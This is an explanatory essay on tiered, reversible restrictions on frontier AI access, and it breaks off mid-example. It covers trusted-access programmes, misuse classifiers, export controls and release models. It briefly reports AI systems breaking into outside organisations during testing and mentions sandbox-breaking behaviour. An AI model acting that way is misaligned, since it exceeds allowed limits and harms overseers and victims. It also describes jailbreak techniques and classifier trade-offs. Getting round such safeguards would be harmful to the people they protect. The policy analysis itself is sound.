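# Graduated and reversible restrictions on access to AI, and the criteria for relaxing them

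## Access to AI systems and the means of restricting it

An access restriction is a limit that a developer or a government places on who may use an AI model, for what, or in what form. Most of these limits apply to frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations could use Claude Mythos Preview. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, considered the model too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). In June 2026, the United States government put export controls on two later Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and lifted them after 18 days.

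These limits are provisional because each rests on a judgement about what a model can do, who might misuse it and how well its protections hold, and any part of that judgement can be wrong three months later. There should therefore be criteria for tightening or relaxing them.

### The forms of access

A model consists mainly of its weights, which are numbers set during training that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else can use it only if someone who has the weights provides access.

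Most people reach a model through a chat product, typing into a website or app and getting a reply from the developer's servers. A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's own software send the requests, so the customer can build the model into other products. In both cases the weights stay with the developer and every request passes through its servers, which gives it a good deal of control. Toh and Jain (2026) point out in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that the developer can monitor use, cap the number of requests, investigate abuse, cut off an account, update the model's protections or withdraw the model altogether.

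Some developers also sell fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples. The developer still keeps the weights, but the customer can change how the model behaves, including by training it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers did this to a closed model. The developer can at least detect such an attempt and close the account.

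With open weights, meaning parameters published for download, it can do neither. In another experiment that Toh and Jain cite, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, Meta's open-weight model, for less than $200 of computing. A developer also can't reverse the release, because nobody can recall the copies.

A gated download is an intermediate option in which the developer gives the weights only to approved applicants. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends it for frontier models that exceed safety thresholds but have clear scientific value, using medical data collections such as UK Biobank as a template. This restriction works only while every approved person keeps the weights private. Meta tried case-by-case approval with its first LLaMA model in February 2023, and the weights were on the open internet a week after it began taking requests (Brammer, 2023, *How Does Access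 Impact Risk?*).

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides access by which part of the model is offered, what a person may do with it, and which group that person belongs to. A developer can vary each of these separately, and the same model can be fully open to one group and closed to another. Describing a model only as "open" or "closed" is therefore too coarse.

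### Safeguards, and ways around them

A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse, such as training it to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions. One safeguard that matters especially for hosted models is a misuse classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. For instance, when the classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocks a request to build a software exploit, a weaker model answers instead and the user receives a notice.

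Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests and sometimes allow harmful ones, so a developer has to choose which mistake it would rather make. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. A larger margin lets fewer attacks through but blocks more legitimate work. A developer can therefore tighten or loosen access by changing the margin, without changing who can use the model.

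A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards exist to block. For example, a user might split a forbidden task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow ones, which unlock one particular harmful behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of harmful behaviours. The company thinks it is probably impossible to make any model immune. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) supports that caution, reporting that the success rate of attacks on safeguards has been falling but remains fairly high. A regulator who hears that someone has jailbroken a model therefore learns very little without also knowing what the jailbreak unlocked.

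Under trusted access, a developer gives users wider use of a model's sensitive capabilities after checking their identity and purpose. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to selected partners for defensive security work. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, runs a broader scheme with two tiers, which it describes in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Applicants go through identity checks, sign legal attestations and accept monitoring. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the filters around the company's general model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper tier, Daybreak Red, gives access to GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with extra training for security work. OpenAI then measured how often each would carry out requests for advanced hacking tasks:

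| Form of access | Share of requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

As the first two rows show, removing the filters made almost no difference on these requests, so nearly all the blocking came from the model's trained refusals. OpenAI trained another version of the model to give trusted users access to this capability.

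### Who can restrict access, and with what

Four parties can stand between a user and a model.

| Party | Instruments | Where its reach ends |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Account terms, identity checks, classifiers, usage caps, withdrawal of the model | Weights that others have already downloaded |
| Cloud or download host | Choice of which models and tiers to carry, suspension of accounts, removal of files | Other hosts, and the developer's own service |
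| Home government | Export licence, ban on official use, informal request to the developer | Models from developers in other countries |
| Foreign government | Order to stop serving residents, blocking order to internet providers or app stores | Users outside its territory |

A restriction that leaves out cloud hosts is incomplete, because many businesses rent a developer's models through a host such as Amazon and never deal with the developer directly. Amazon's Bedrock service has carried both of OpenAI's restricted tiers since August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak models are now available on AWS* (2026).

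Home governments have the most ways to restrict access to AI, and the United States used several against Anthropic in 2026. Harris and Cho, in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, describe how in February, after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance, the president told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology and the Defense Department moved to label it a supply-chain risk. Those measures governed what the state and its contractors could use. The export licence in June was much broader, covering every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

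It is unsettled whether the law allows this. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, notes that the department had never treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology, or remote use through an API as an export. Three of its own advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, weigh against its new position, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power it assumed it already had. One of Anthropic's customers sued. An informal request avoids these difficulties. In the same month, another developer agreed to the government's request to release its new models first to a small group of trusted partners.

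The June order also showed that every instrument in the table is limited by what a developer can verify about its users. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so an order aimed at foreigners also shut out Americans.

### The reasons for restriction

Of the reasons for restricting access, the risk of cyberattack has the most direct evidence. OpenAI's safety rules include a "Critical" level for hacking ability. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), a model at that level can find unknown flaws in several well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person directing each step. GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach it. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is below that level, to find two unknown flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. An attacker could have combined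 the flaws to break out of one of the browser's protective barriers, but the researchers reported them to Google. Cyber capabilities are difficult to restrict because defenders and attackers need the same help from a model until the last step, when a defender reports the flaw and an attacker exploits it.

The biological case for restriction is more precautionary. Developers fear that a model could help someone without specialist training make a biological weapon. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers strengthened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models had crossed a danger threshold. This is weaker evidence than a demonstrated ability, but it may be enough to justify restriction when the potential harm is so large.

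Loss of control means that a model acts against the intentions of the people who run it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such incidents from 2026: an OpenAI system broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic found on reviewing 141,000 test runs that Claude had hacked three organisations. It is unclear how much limiting customer access would help, because the Anthropic cases arose in the developer's own testing. They are stronger evidence for limiting what a model may do inside the company.

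Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants mandatory government testing for all of these risks and for automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Developers also have a commercial reason to restrict access, because rivals can train a cheaper model on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has linked nearly 200 million exchanges with Claude to suspected distillation campaigns, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. A restriction that protects the public may also protect a company's lead, which is a reason to ask for the evidence behind it.

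### The costs, and how to weigh them

Restrictions harm defenders first. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them have faced high refusal rates across frontier models, and OpenAI concedes that its filters can block legitimate defensive work. The 1.5% figure does not measure that harm, because the test behind it included requests that most people would want a public model to refuse, such as one for a tool to get past the password protection on a Mac.

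Restrictions on access also hurt researchers. Kembery and colleagues argue that safety research needs deep access to models, and that the best time to do it may be while models are still fairly harmless. They also worry that restrictions concentrate power over the technology among those who decide who gets access. For ordinary users, restrictions are mostly an irritation. For example, the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5 in June flags harmless requests more often during routine coding.

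To set such costs against the danger, one needs the idea of marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other available tools. The jailbreak behind the June controls shows how it works. Fable 5 had produced code to exploit a software flaw, and when Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5, all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, blocking Fable 5 took almost nothing away from an attacker. (Anthropic, of course, had every interest in this result.)

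The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk accumulate, which is a good objection to relying on marginal risk alone. If each of ten successive releases raises the risk by 5%, each looks acceptable compared with the one before, and by the end the risk is 63% higher. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one restriction achieves, but somebody also has to track the total.

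### Finished models and models in training

Public debate often conflates restrictions on access to AI with pauses in its development. Anthropic announced both on 30 November 2026, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. It paused the general release of new advanced models, which restricts access to models already built, and delayed development by postponing the early training of its next model from November to January.

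Meta's safety framework, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises, makes the same distinction. A model at its "high" risk level is not released, while development of a model at the "critical" level stops. Withholding a model and stopping its development require different tools and different evidence. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) separates limits on training from limits on inference (running a trained model), and notes that limits on training matter less once a dangerous model exists. The case for pausing training rests on forecasts, because nobody can test a model that has not been trained, whereas testers can examine a finished model, attack its safeguards and compare it with its rivals. Pausing training is a separate subject with its own literature on chips and data centres.

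A third measure in Anthropic's announcement restricts access for the company's own staff, who will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

### Why a restriction goes out of date

Competitors are the main reason that a sound restriction becomes too strong. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports Amodei's estimate that the leading American developers are usually a few months apart and that their lead over Chinese companies is seldom more than a year. The Chinese company Moonshot released major models in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. Once a rival offers the same capability with fewer checks, the original restriction mostly stops people who obey it. Better safeguards can also make a restriction too strong, because they reduce the danger that justified it.

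A restriction can also become too weak even if nobody changes it. Someone may find a broader jailbreak, or users may connect the model to new tools and discover that it can do more than its testers saw. Developers therefore can't tell from elapsed time or the model's age whether to tighten or relax a restriction. They sometimes have to decide quickly. OpenAI delayed Astra over its hacking ability in early August 2026, and by 10 September it had released the model with stricter isolation and monitoring.

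In 2024, Kembery and colleagues asked frontier AI companies to publish their criteria for widening access, withdrawing it and refusing release. To write such criteria, companies have to specify which observations count and how far each should tighten or relax the restriction.

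## Graduated restriction: the steps between open access and none

Criteria for how far to tighten or relax a restriction are useful only if there are intermediate levels to choose from. A graduated response provides a set of restrictions ordered by severity, and a developer or government applies the mildest one that is adequate.

Each step specifies who may use the model, for what, and in what form. Each also blocks everything the step below it blocks, and something more. A step is adequate if whoever is in charge has decided to accept the risk that remains, and the rule is to choose the least restrictive adequate step. Suppose a developer will accept a risk of 5 on some scale, and estimates the remaining risk at 40 with no restriction, 12 at the first step, 4 at the second and 1 at the third. Under the rule, the developer chooses the second step. The third would be safer, but it would shut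 out users to remove a risk the developer had already agreed to accept. Toh and Jain express the same rule as a formula, which makes access as broad as possible while keeping expected harm within a tolerance the regulator chooses. In practice nobody has such figures, and people who argue about a particular restriction mostly disagree about the estimates.

Under graduated restriction, access can be tightened or relaxed in steps. A one-off licence has no steps, because the authority makes a single yes-or-no decision about a model. If the model is slightly too dangerous, the authority has to approve or refuse it, even if it would rather limit access. Staged release has steps, but only towards wider access. The developer starts with a few users and adds more, with no plan for going back.

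### What a developer can vary

The most familiar approach is to vary access by user, who may be anonymous, identified, or a member of an organisation that the developer has vetted. A developer can also vary access by capability. For example, approval under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* relaxes the safeguards on hacking but leaves those on biology in place.

A limit on the number of requests hinders someone searching thousands of programs for a way in more than someone checking their own program, who needs far fewer. A limit on how long the model may work at one task has a similar effect. When OpenAI let two of its models run for 600 turns instead of 300 on a test of exploit-building, the weaker model closed part of its gap with the stronger one.

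Tools are a fourth dimension of access, since a model that can run code and reach the internet can carry out an attack that a text-only model can only describe. OpenAI urges its security customers to use a mode that reviews any action needing special permissions before the model takes it.

The last dimension is how long the developer keeps logs, which investigators need to trace an attack. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* gives 30 days as the default for Mythos models.

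Restrictions that differ along these dimensions have no single natural order from mild to severe. A student would find a limit of ten requests a day for everyone milder than unlimited use for vetted firms only, while the head of a bank's security team would find it harsher. Whoever designs a graduated system has to choose which combinations to use and in what order, and that choice does much to determine which users are restricted most.

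### A worked ladder

Here is one possible path for a model that can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working exploits for them.

| Step | Who may do what | What it newly blocks | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anyone may use the whole model, which refuses openly malicious requests. The developer keeps logs for 30 days. | Requests with a stated harmful aim | Customers who can't let others store their data |
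| 2 | Only identified users may have exploits written | Anonymous exploit-building | Security testers who can't or won't prove who they are |
| 3 | Only identified users may search for flaws, and only vetted organisations may have exploits written | Anonymous flaw-hunting, and exploit-building by individuals | Independent researchers, and programmers whose debugging looks like flaw-hunting |
| 4 | Only vetted organisations may prompt the model. Others can buy products that return its patches and alerts. | All direct use by the public | Everyone who wanted the model for something else |
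| 5 | Only a named list of organisations that maintain critical software may use it, from approved network addresses | Use by vetted firms off the list, and the products | Smaller firms, and most firms abroad |
| 6 | Nobody outside the developer may use it | All outside use | All defenders |

The step needed depends on the attacker. An amateur with a free account would have to give his name at step 2 before getting an exploit, which would probably deter most amateurs. A criminal group can buy a stolen identity, but at step 3 it would have to pass as a security company. An intelligence service can set up a real company with real staff, so steps 3 and 4 might only delay it.

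The largest loss of legitimate use comes between step 3 and step 4, when people such as novelists and accountants lose access to the model because it can be used to attack web browsers. A developer with a commercial product therefore has a strong reason to make step 3 work.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic began near the restrictive end of this range with its model Mythos Preview. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises and completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in three of ten attempts. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gave the model to twelve launch partners (including Anthropic itself) and some 40 other organisations for defensive work on their own code and on open-source software.

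On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. *Expanding Project Glasswing* said that widening access further would require highly robust safeguards, which to the company's knowledge no developer yet had, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone. In the month before, it had doubled the staff working on safeguards, but it had also given up a good deal of precision, with classifiers that blocked a wide range of harmless security work and nearly all of biology. Even so, Anthropic reported that the classifiers triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

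Mythos 5, the same model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, went to Glasswing partners. In terms of the ladder, Anthropic had moved from step 5 to roughly step 3 without giving the public the hacking ability that had kept it at step 5. (A government order closed both models for part of June.)

In August, Anthropic added an option similar to the products in step 4. The company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can prompt a model directly. Anthropic's partners therefore build tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a patch or an alert. A hospital can use such a tool to repair its software, but no one there can ask the model for an exploit.

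Since October, Anthropic has offered vetted users three tiers of access. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking whether a suspected flaw is real. Individuals can apply, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Red Team Access adds exploit development and authorised test attacks on the organisation's own systems, for up to 75 people. Specialized Access is for teams of up to 25 that test power grids, flight systems or payments between banks, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. A firm needs separate approval to use any tier in work for clients. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower one get the lower one during the review.

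### OpenAI's tiers

OpenAI's two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, have changed since their launch in August 2026. What a tier gives now depends on the model, according to OpenAI:

| Model | Ordinary account | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation also has Red | Fewer refusals |
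| GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A Blue user who switches from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.2 Sol goes back to the standard safeguards. The Blue tier has kept its name but become stricter for newer models. A staged-release scheme would not allow for this change.

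To get Blue, an individual must be an adult with a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that the identity check includes a government ID. Members who don't comply drop back to ordinary access but keep their accounts. OpenAI opened Red to approved individuals at launch but now takes applications only from businesses. API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from internet addresses on an approved list.

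*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) treats graduated restriction as the middle ground between a closed model and a public one. It contrasts Glasswing's small group of participants with OpenAI's plan, already under way that spring, to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A closed model is harder to misuse, but its defensive benefit is narrow and depends on one company's private decisions about who gets access.

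### The classifier as a dial

With tiers, a developer can treat two people differently when they send the same request. A classifier that evaluates only the request can't do that, so the developer has to decide what to block based on the content of the request. In the simplest version, the classifier scores each request by how harmful it looks, and the system blocks everything above a threshold. The developer can widen the safety margin by lowering the threshold, in steps as small as it likes.

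Lowering a classifier's threshold stops more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose a model receives a million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. At one threshold, the classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others, so it lets 100 harmful requests through and blocks 9,990 harmless ones. At a lower threshold, it catches 99% and wrongly flags 5%, so it lets 10 harmful requests through and blocks 49,950 harmless ones. The lower threshold stops 90 more harmful requests but blocks 39,960 more harmless ones, or 444 for each. That could be justified if a harmful request might lead to an attack on a hospital, but clearly not if it would produce something that any search engine returns.

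Anthropic both tightened and relaxed its restrictions on Fable 5 in 2026. In June, after Amazon researchers got the model to identify software flaws, the company added a stricter classifier that blocks their technique more than 99% of the time. In August, it relaxed the restrictions on biology. It had launched Fable 5 with almost every biology question blocked because it would otherwise have had to hold back the whole model for weeks or months. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a new classifier cut the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85%. People could now ask about lab results and symptoms, while virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed blocked.

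A developer can block fewer harmless requests by raising the threshold for blocking, which also lets more harmful requests through, or by building a classifier that separates the two more accurately, which adds no such risk. The August change was at least partly of the second kind, since Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules with advice from outside experts and retrained it. Fable 5.2, released in November, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks than its predecessor in Anthropic's early testing. The company says that the safeguards are just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The number of blocks is not enough to check that claim, which also requires the share of harmful requests that got through before and after.

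### Moving users and moving systems

Supporters of differential access, an idea that predates both companies' programmes, argue that developers usually decide on access based on how criminals could use a capability, and neglect to ask which defenders could use it safely. If defenders have no access to a model while a hostile state builds or steals an equivalent one, they face attacks they have had no chance to prepare for.

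Differential access has three settings. For weak capabilities, the developer promotes access by publishing the model or even paying defenders to adopt it. For stronger capabilities, it manages access in tiers. Makers of operating systems and security products are in the top tier and get nearly everything, because a flaw in their software affects everybody. Smaller security firms and independent researchers get partial access, such as help showing that a flaw is real, but not a plan for attacking a particular target. Everyone else gets the model with its safeguards on. For the most dangerous capabilities, the developer denies access by default and grants it only to a handful of defenders.

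A user's place in the scheme depends on how well it can protect the model and how much depends on the user's own security. Places can change as users mature and as defenders repair old flaws. A great deal depends on a water company's security, for instance, but the company may have almost no security staff, so it would often do better to get help from a supplier with access than to get access itself.

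Toh and Jain assign each AI system to one of three tiers, which determines who may use it. The lowest tier, for learning, is open to anyone and deliberately limited in capability. The middle tier, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that grow stricter as capability rises. The top tier, for full frontier systems, is open only to vetted organisations and requires complete records of use. An assessor rates each system on capability, autonomy, the stakes of the field it works in, and a combined measure of its intended use and proven safety. The highest of the four ratings decides the tier. A coding agent of middling ability that runs for long periods without supervision can therefore be placed in the top tier because of its autonomy alone.

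A system may be moved up a tier provisionally until its developer shows that its safeguards are sound. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who is best placed to meet it. Toh and Jain would give the decision to an independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, because developers would otherwise rate their own systems unchecked.

Deciding what counts as the system is difficult. If it is the model alone, Fable 5 belongs in the top tier with Mythos 5, and hundreds of millions of harmless requests would be restricted too. If it includes the model's classifiers, Fable 5 might belong in a lower tier, but that placement would depend on a safeguard that somebody may soon break. Differential access handles this case more easily because it allows for safeguards that reduce what a model can do for a particular user.

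### Why mild steps need a severe one

The theory behind graduated sanctions comes from Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), they drew enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator uses persuasion at the wide base, where most cases end. The steps above it are warnings, then fines, then criminal penalties and, at the narrow top, loss of the licence to operate.

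Ayres and Braithwaite argued that a regulator needs the whole pyramid of sanctions. If it can only revoke licences, it will hardly ever act, since no court or minister would let it close a company over a late form, and companies know this. If it can only warn and fine, some companies will treat the fines as a business expense. With a full range, the regulator can start gently, and companies take the mild measures seriously because they know harsher ones can follow.

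Suppose a small reseller earns $1,000 a month by letting outsiders use its vetted account, and the developer has a 10% chance of catching it in any month. The developer gives a warning the first time and permanently cuts off access, worth $50,000 to the firm, the second time. Once warned, the firm faces an expected loss of $5,000 a month if it continues, which is more than it earns from reselling, so it stops and the developer never has to cut it off. But if the firm thinks there is only a 10% chance that the developer would cut off a paying customer, the expected loss falls to $500 a month, which is less than it earns, and the warning has no effect.

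Both developers have a form of graduated restriction. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a customer's access at its discretion. If an organisation commits the lesser breach of exceeding its permitted number of users, Anthropic suspends the whole organisation's special access until the number is back within the limit.

But the pyramid explains only part of graduated restriction, because it is a theory about people and companies, who can change their conduct when threatened. Warnings don't reduce a model's ability to break into networks. A developer with a dangerous new model should start at whichever step the evidence supports, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, rather than try the mildest step first and see what happens.

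### Objections

Critics of vetting say it favours large incumbents, and the best evidence for this comes from Glasswing. Mosk compared large American companies that had Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology companies that didn't. The companies with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed, an increase of about 36 per company per month, and fixed them as quickly as before. Independent researchers, who earn bounties by finding flaws in other people's software, had no access. Those who had worked only on the code of companies with access reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch.

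Entry requirements add to the advantage of large, established firms. For Red Team Access, a testing firm without an established credential needs a year of business registration, two certified testers and a recent test report or client reference. OpenAI makes a customer cover third parties' losses if someone breaks the rules using the customer's access credentials, and it removes the usual cap on the customer's liability. A bank can bear this liability more easily than a four-person firm. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that defenders in some countries may also go without frontier models because of price, infrastructure or another state's export decision, while their enemies use such models to attack.

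Defenders of vetting can reply that the benefit spreads, because billions of people use the software that Apple, Google and Microsoft repair. Mosk's results partly support them. The researchers stayed in the market and reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' code, some of which may have needed the attention more. The extra disclosures didn't seem to help attackers. The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but the number exploited didn't change, so the lower share isn't evidence that attacks became rarer. The comparison is limited because Anthropic chose the companies and disclosed flaws are only a rough measure of security.

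Developers have also tried to widen access. Anthropic is offering $35 million in credits for work on open-source software, and individuals can now get its lowest tier. I don't expect this to satisfy an independent researcher whose work requires exploits, since both companies now reserve their upper tiers for organisations.

A second objection is that tiers don't reliably keep unvetted people out. A vetted user can share a login, resell access or pass on answers, and OpenAI's ban on resale stops only people who keep to their agreements. A hardware key makes a stolen password useless, but it doesn't stop the account's owner from typing in other people's questions. Vetting can also fail at the developer's end. OpenAI had to remove access from some individual Blue accounts after finding a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to apply again. The company says in its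 application form for businesses that it doesn't expect identity checks to prevent all misuse.

A leaked account is a much smaller loss than leaked weights, because the developer can still close it. Caps on users limit how much access can be resold, and products that return only patches limit it further, although a patch also shows an attacker where the flaw was. Leaks are therefore a reason to put the most dangerous capabilities behind several controls, as OpenAI does with GPT-6 Cyber.

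Steps can also be too far apart to match the threat. In OpenAI's August test of advanced hacking requests, Blue unlocked almost none of the requests and Red unlocked 95% of them, so a defender who needed slightly more access than Blue gave had to ask for nearly everything. The test somewhat exaggerates the problem because it left out the everyday defensive work that OpenAI designed Blue for. But an older model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, completed 57.3% of the same requests, so an intermediate step was technically possible.

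Developers can split a step that is too large, as Anthropic did when it replaced a single level of verified access with three. They can also address a narrow threat by retraining a classifier, without changing the tiers. But each additional tier needs its own entry requirements and people to check them. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are already taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

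## Reversibility: what can be undone, and at what cost

Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can restore the situation that existed before a decision, whether that decision opened access or closed it. If a developer or government picks the wrong step, the harm depends largely on whether it can go back.

A decision is often much easier to reverse than its consequences. As *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out, some effects fade once people stop sustaining them, while others last until somebody works to undo them. If a developer loosens a classifier for a week, the supply of new exploits stops when it tightens the classifier again, but the exploits that attackers obtained during that week keep working until software makers fix the flaws and users install the fixes.

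### Opening access

A developer can easily withdraw hosted access. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's order arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on 12 June, and the company announced the same day that it was disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. But withdrawal doesn't undo earlier use. A customer who has already obtained an exploit from the model still has it, and a rival that has trained its own model on the answers keeps that model.

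Publishing weights is irreversible in a much stronger sense, because the copies stay in circulation. When someone finds a jailbreak for a hosted model, the developer can add a classifier, as Anthropic did in June. If the weights are open, the developer can only publish a safer version, and anyone with bad intentions can keep using the old one.

The danger from published weights can also grow after their release. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, whose weights the company published in July 2026. Few amateurs have that many chips now, but the weights will still be available when computing gets cheaper.

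Some users want model weights because nobody can withdraw them. A US national-security memorandum of June 2026 requires federal agencies to prevent vendors from unilaterally disabling or materially changing the agencies' mission systems. In the same month, another arm of the government made Anthropic switch off two models that its customers were using.

### Whom withholding delays

The irreversibility of publishing open weights is a reason not to do it, but not a decisive one, because some attackers will get a similar capability anyway. Commey's paper uses a welfare model of this problem to compare four policies: controlled access, a period of access for selected defenders followed by public release, open weights with safeguards, and open weights with minimal restrictions.

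The model has three groups of users. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, can steal weights, copy a hosted model's abilities or use a foreign equivalent. Defenders can also find substitutes, though perhaps more slowly. Opportunistic attackers mostly depend on public access. Under restriction, adversaries and defenders each obtain a substitute at a random time, with a constant rate of success. The baseline rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so the average waits are about 1.05 and 1.43 years. Immediate release gives everyone the capability. Welfare is the benefit of access minus the harm, with later years discounted, and open weights carry an additional one-time penalty because nobody can recall them.

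Commey proves that restricting access to a capability gives sophisticated adversaries more discounted time with it than it gives defenders if and only if the adversaries find substitutes faster. A group that finds substitutes at rate λ gets λ/(ρ(λ+ρ)) years of discounted time, where ρ is the discount rate. At the baseline discount rate of 0.35, adversaries get 2.09 years and defenders get 1.90.

A restricted group still lacks a substitute at time t with probability e^(−λt), so immediate release raises its chance of having the capability by that amount. At one year, the gain is 39 percentage points for sophisticated adversaries, 50 for defenders, and close to 100 for an opportunistic attacker with no other source. Release can therefore help defenders more than sophisticated adversaries, while helping opportunistic attackers the most.

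In the simple version of the model, the case for release always gets stronger as adversaries find substitutes faster. Above some rate of substitution, broad release may be better than control, and that threshold usually falls when a wider circle of defenders produces more protection. But if opportunistic misuse or irreversible losses are bad enough, control is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

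Commey also calculates the probability that selected defenders will deploy protection before adversaries find a substitute and before public release. If defenders deploy at a rate of μ a year and have a head start of τ years, the probability is μ/(μ+λ) × (1−e^(−(μ+λ)τ)), where λ is now the yearly rate at which adversaries find a substitute. At the baseline deployment rate of 2.5, a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders (0.5) and fast adversaries (4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure.

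Commey then ran a fuller version of the model on 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

| Policy | Welfare in the baseline | Share of combinations in which it came first |
|---|---|---|
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Open weights, minimally restricted | −1.955 | 6.8% |

These shares are not probabilities, and they depend heavily on the range of assumptions. Controlled access ranked first in 7.7% of combinations when Commey used a narrow range and in 32.3% when he used a wide one. He didn't estimate the inputs from data, so the model can't show that any particular developer should publish its weights. It is more useful for identifying what the developer would have to find out.

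The model has an important gap for judging reversibility, because the laboratory commits to a policy at the start and never learns whether the threat is worse or milder than it thought. The ability to change course therefore has no value in the model beyond avoiding the fixed cost attached to open weights.

Commey's practical advice partly fills the gap. He recommends that developers state in advance what would reopen a release decision, such as new foreign weights, a material fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed the safeguards, or defenders' failure to deploy promised protections. Each should prompt a review before the next generation of models. For a hosted model, a review could widen or narrow access. Once a developer has published the weights, a review can change only the developer's later decisions.

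### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed in 1974 why the ability to change course has a value of its own. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains the argument with a forest that a government could clear for farming. If the government waits, it can still clear the forest later, but if it clears the forest now, it can't restore it after discovering that it was precious. So when the forest's future value is uncertain and better information is coming, waiting can be worth more than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits would show.

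The argument also applies to a new AI model. Suppose access is worth 10 in each of two periods. There is a 30% chance that the threat proves severe, in which case having the model available in the second period causes 50 in harm. Before the second period begins, everyone learns whether the threat is severe.

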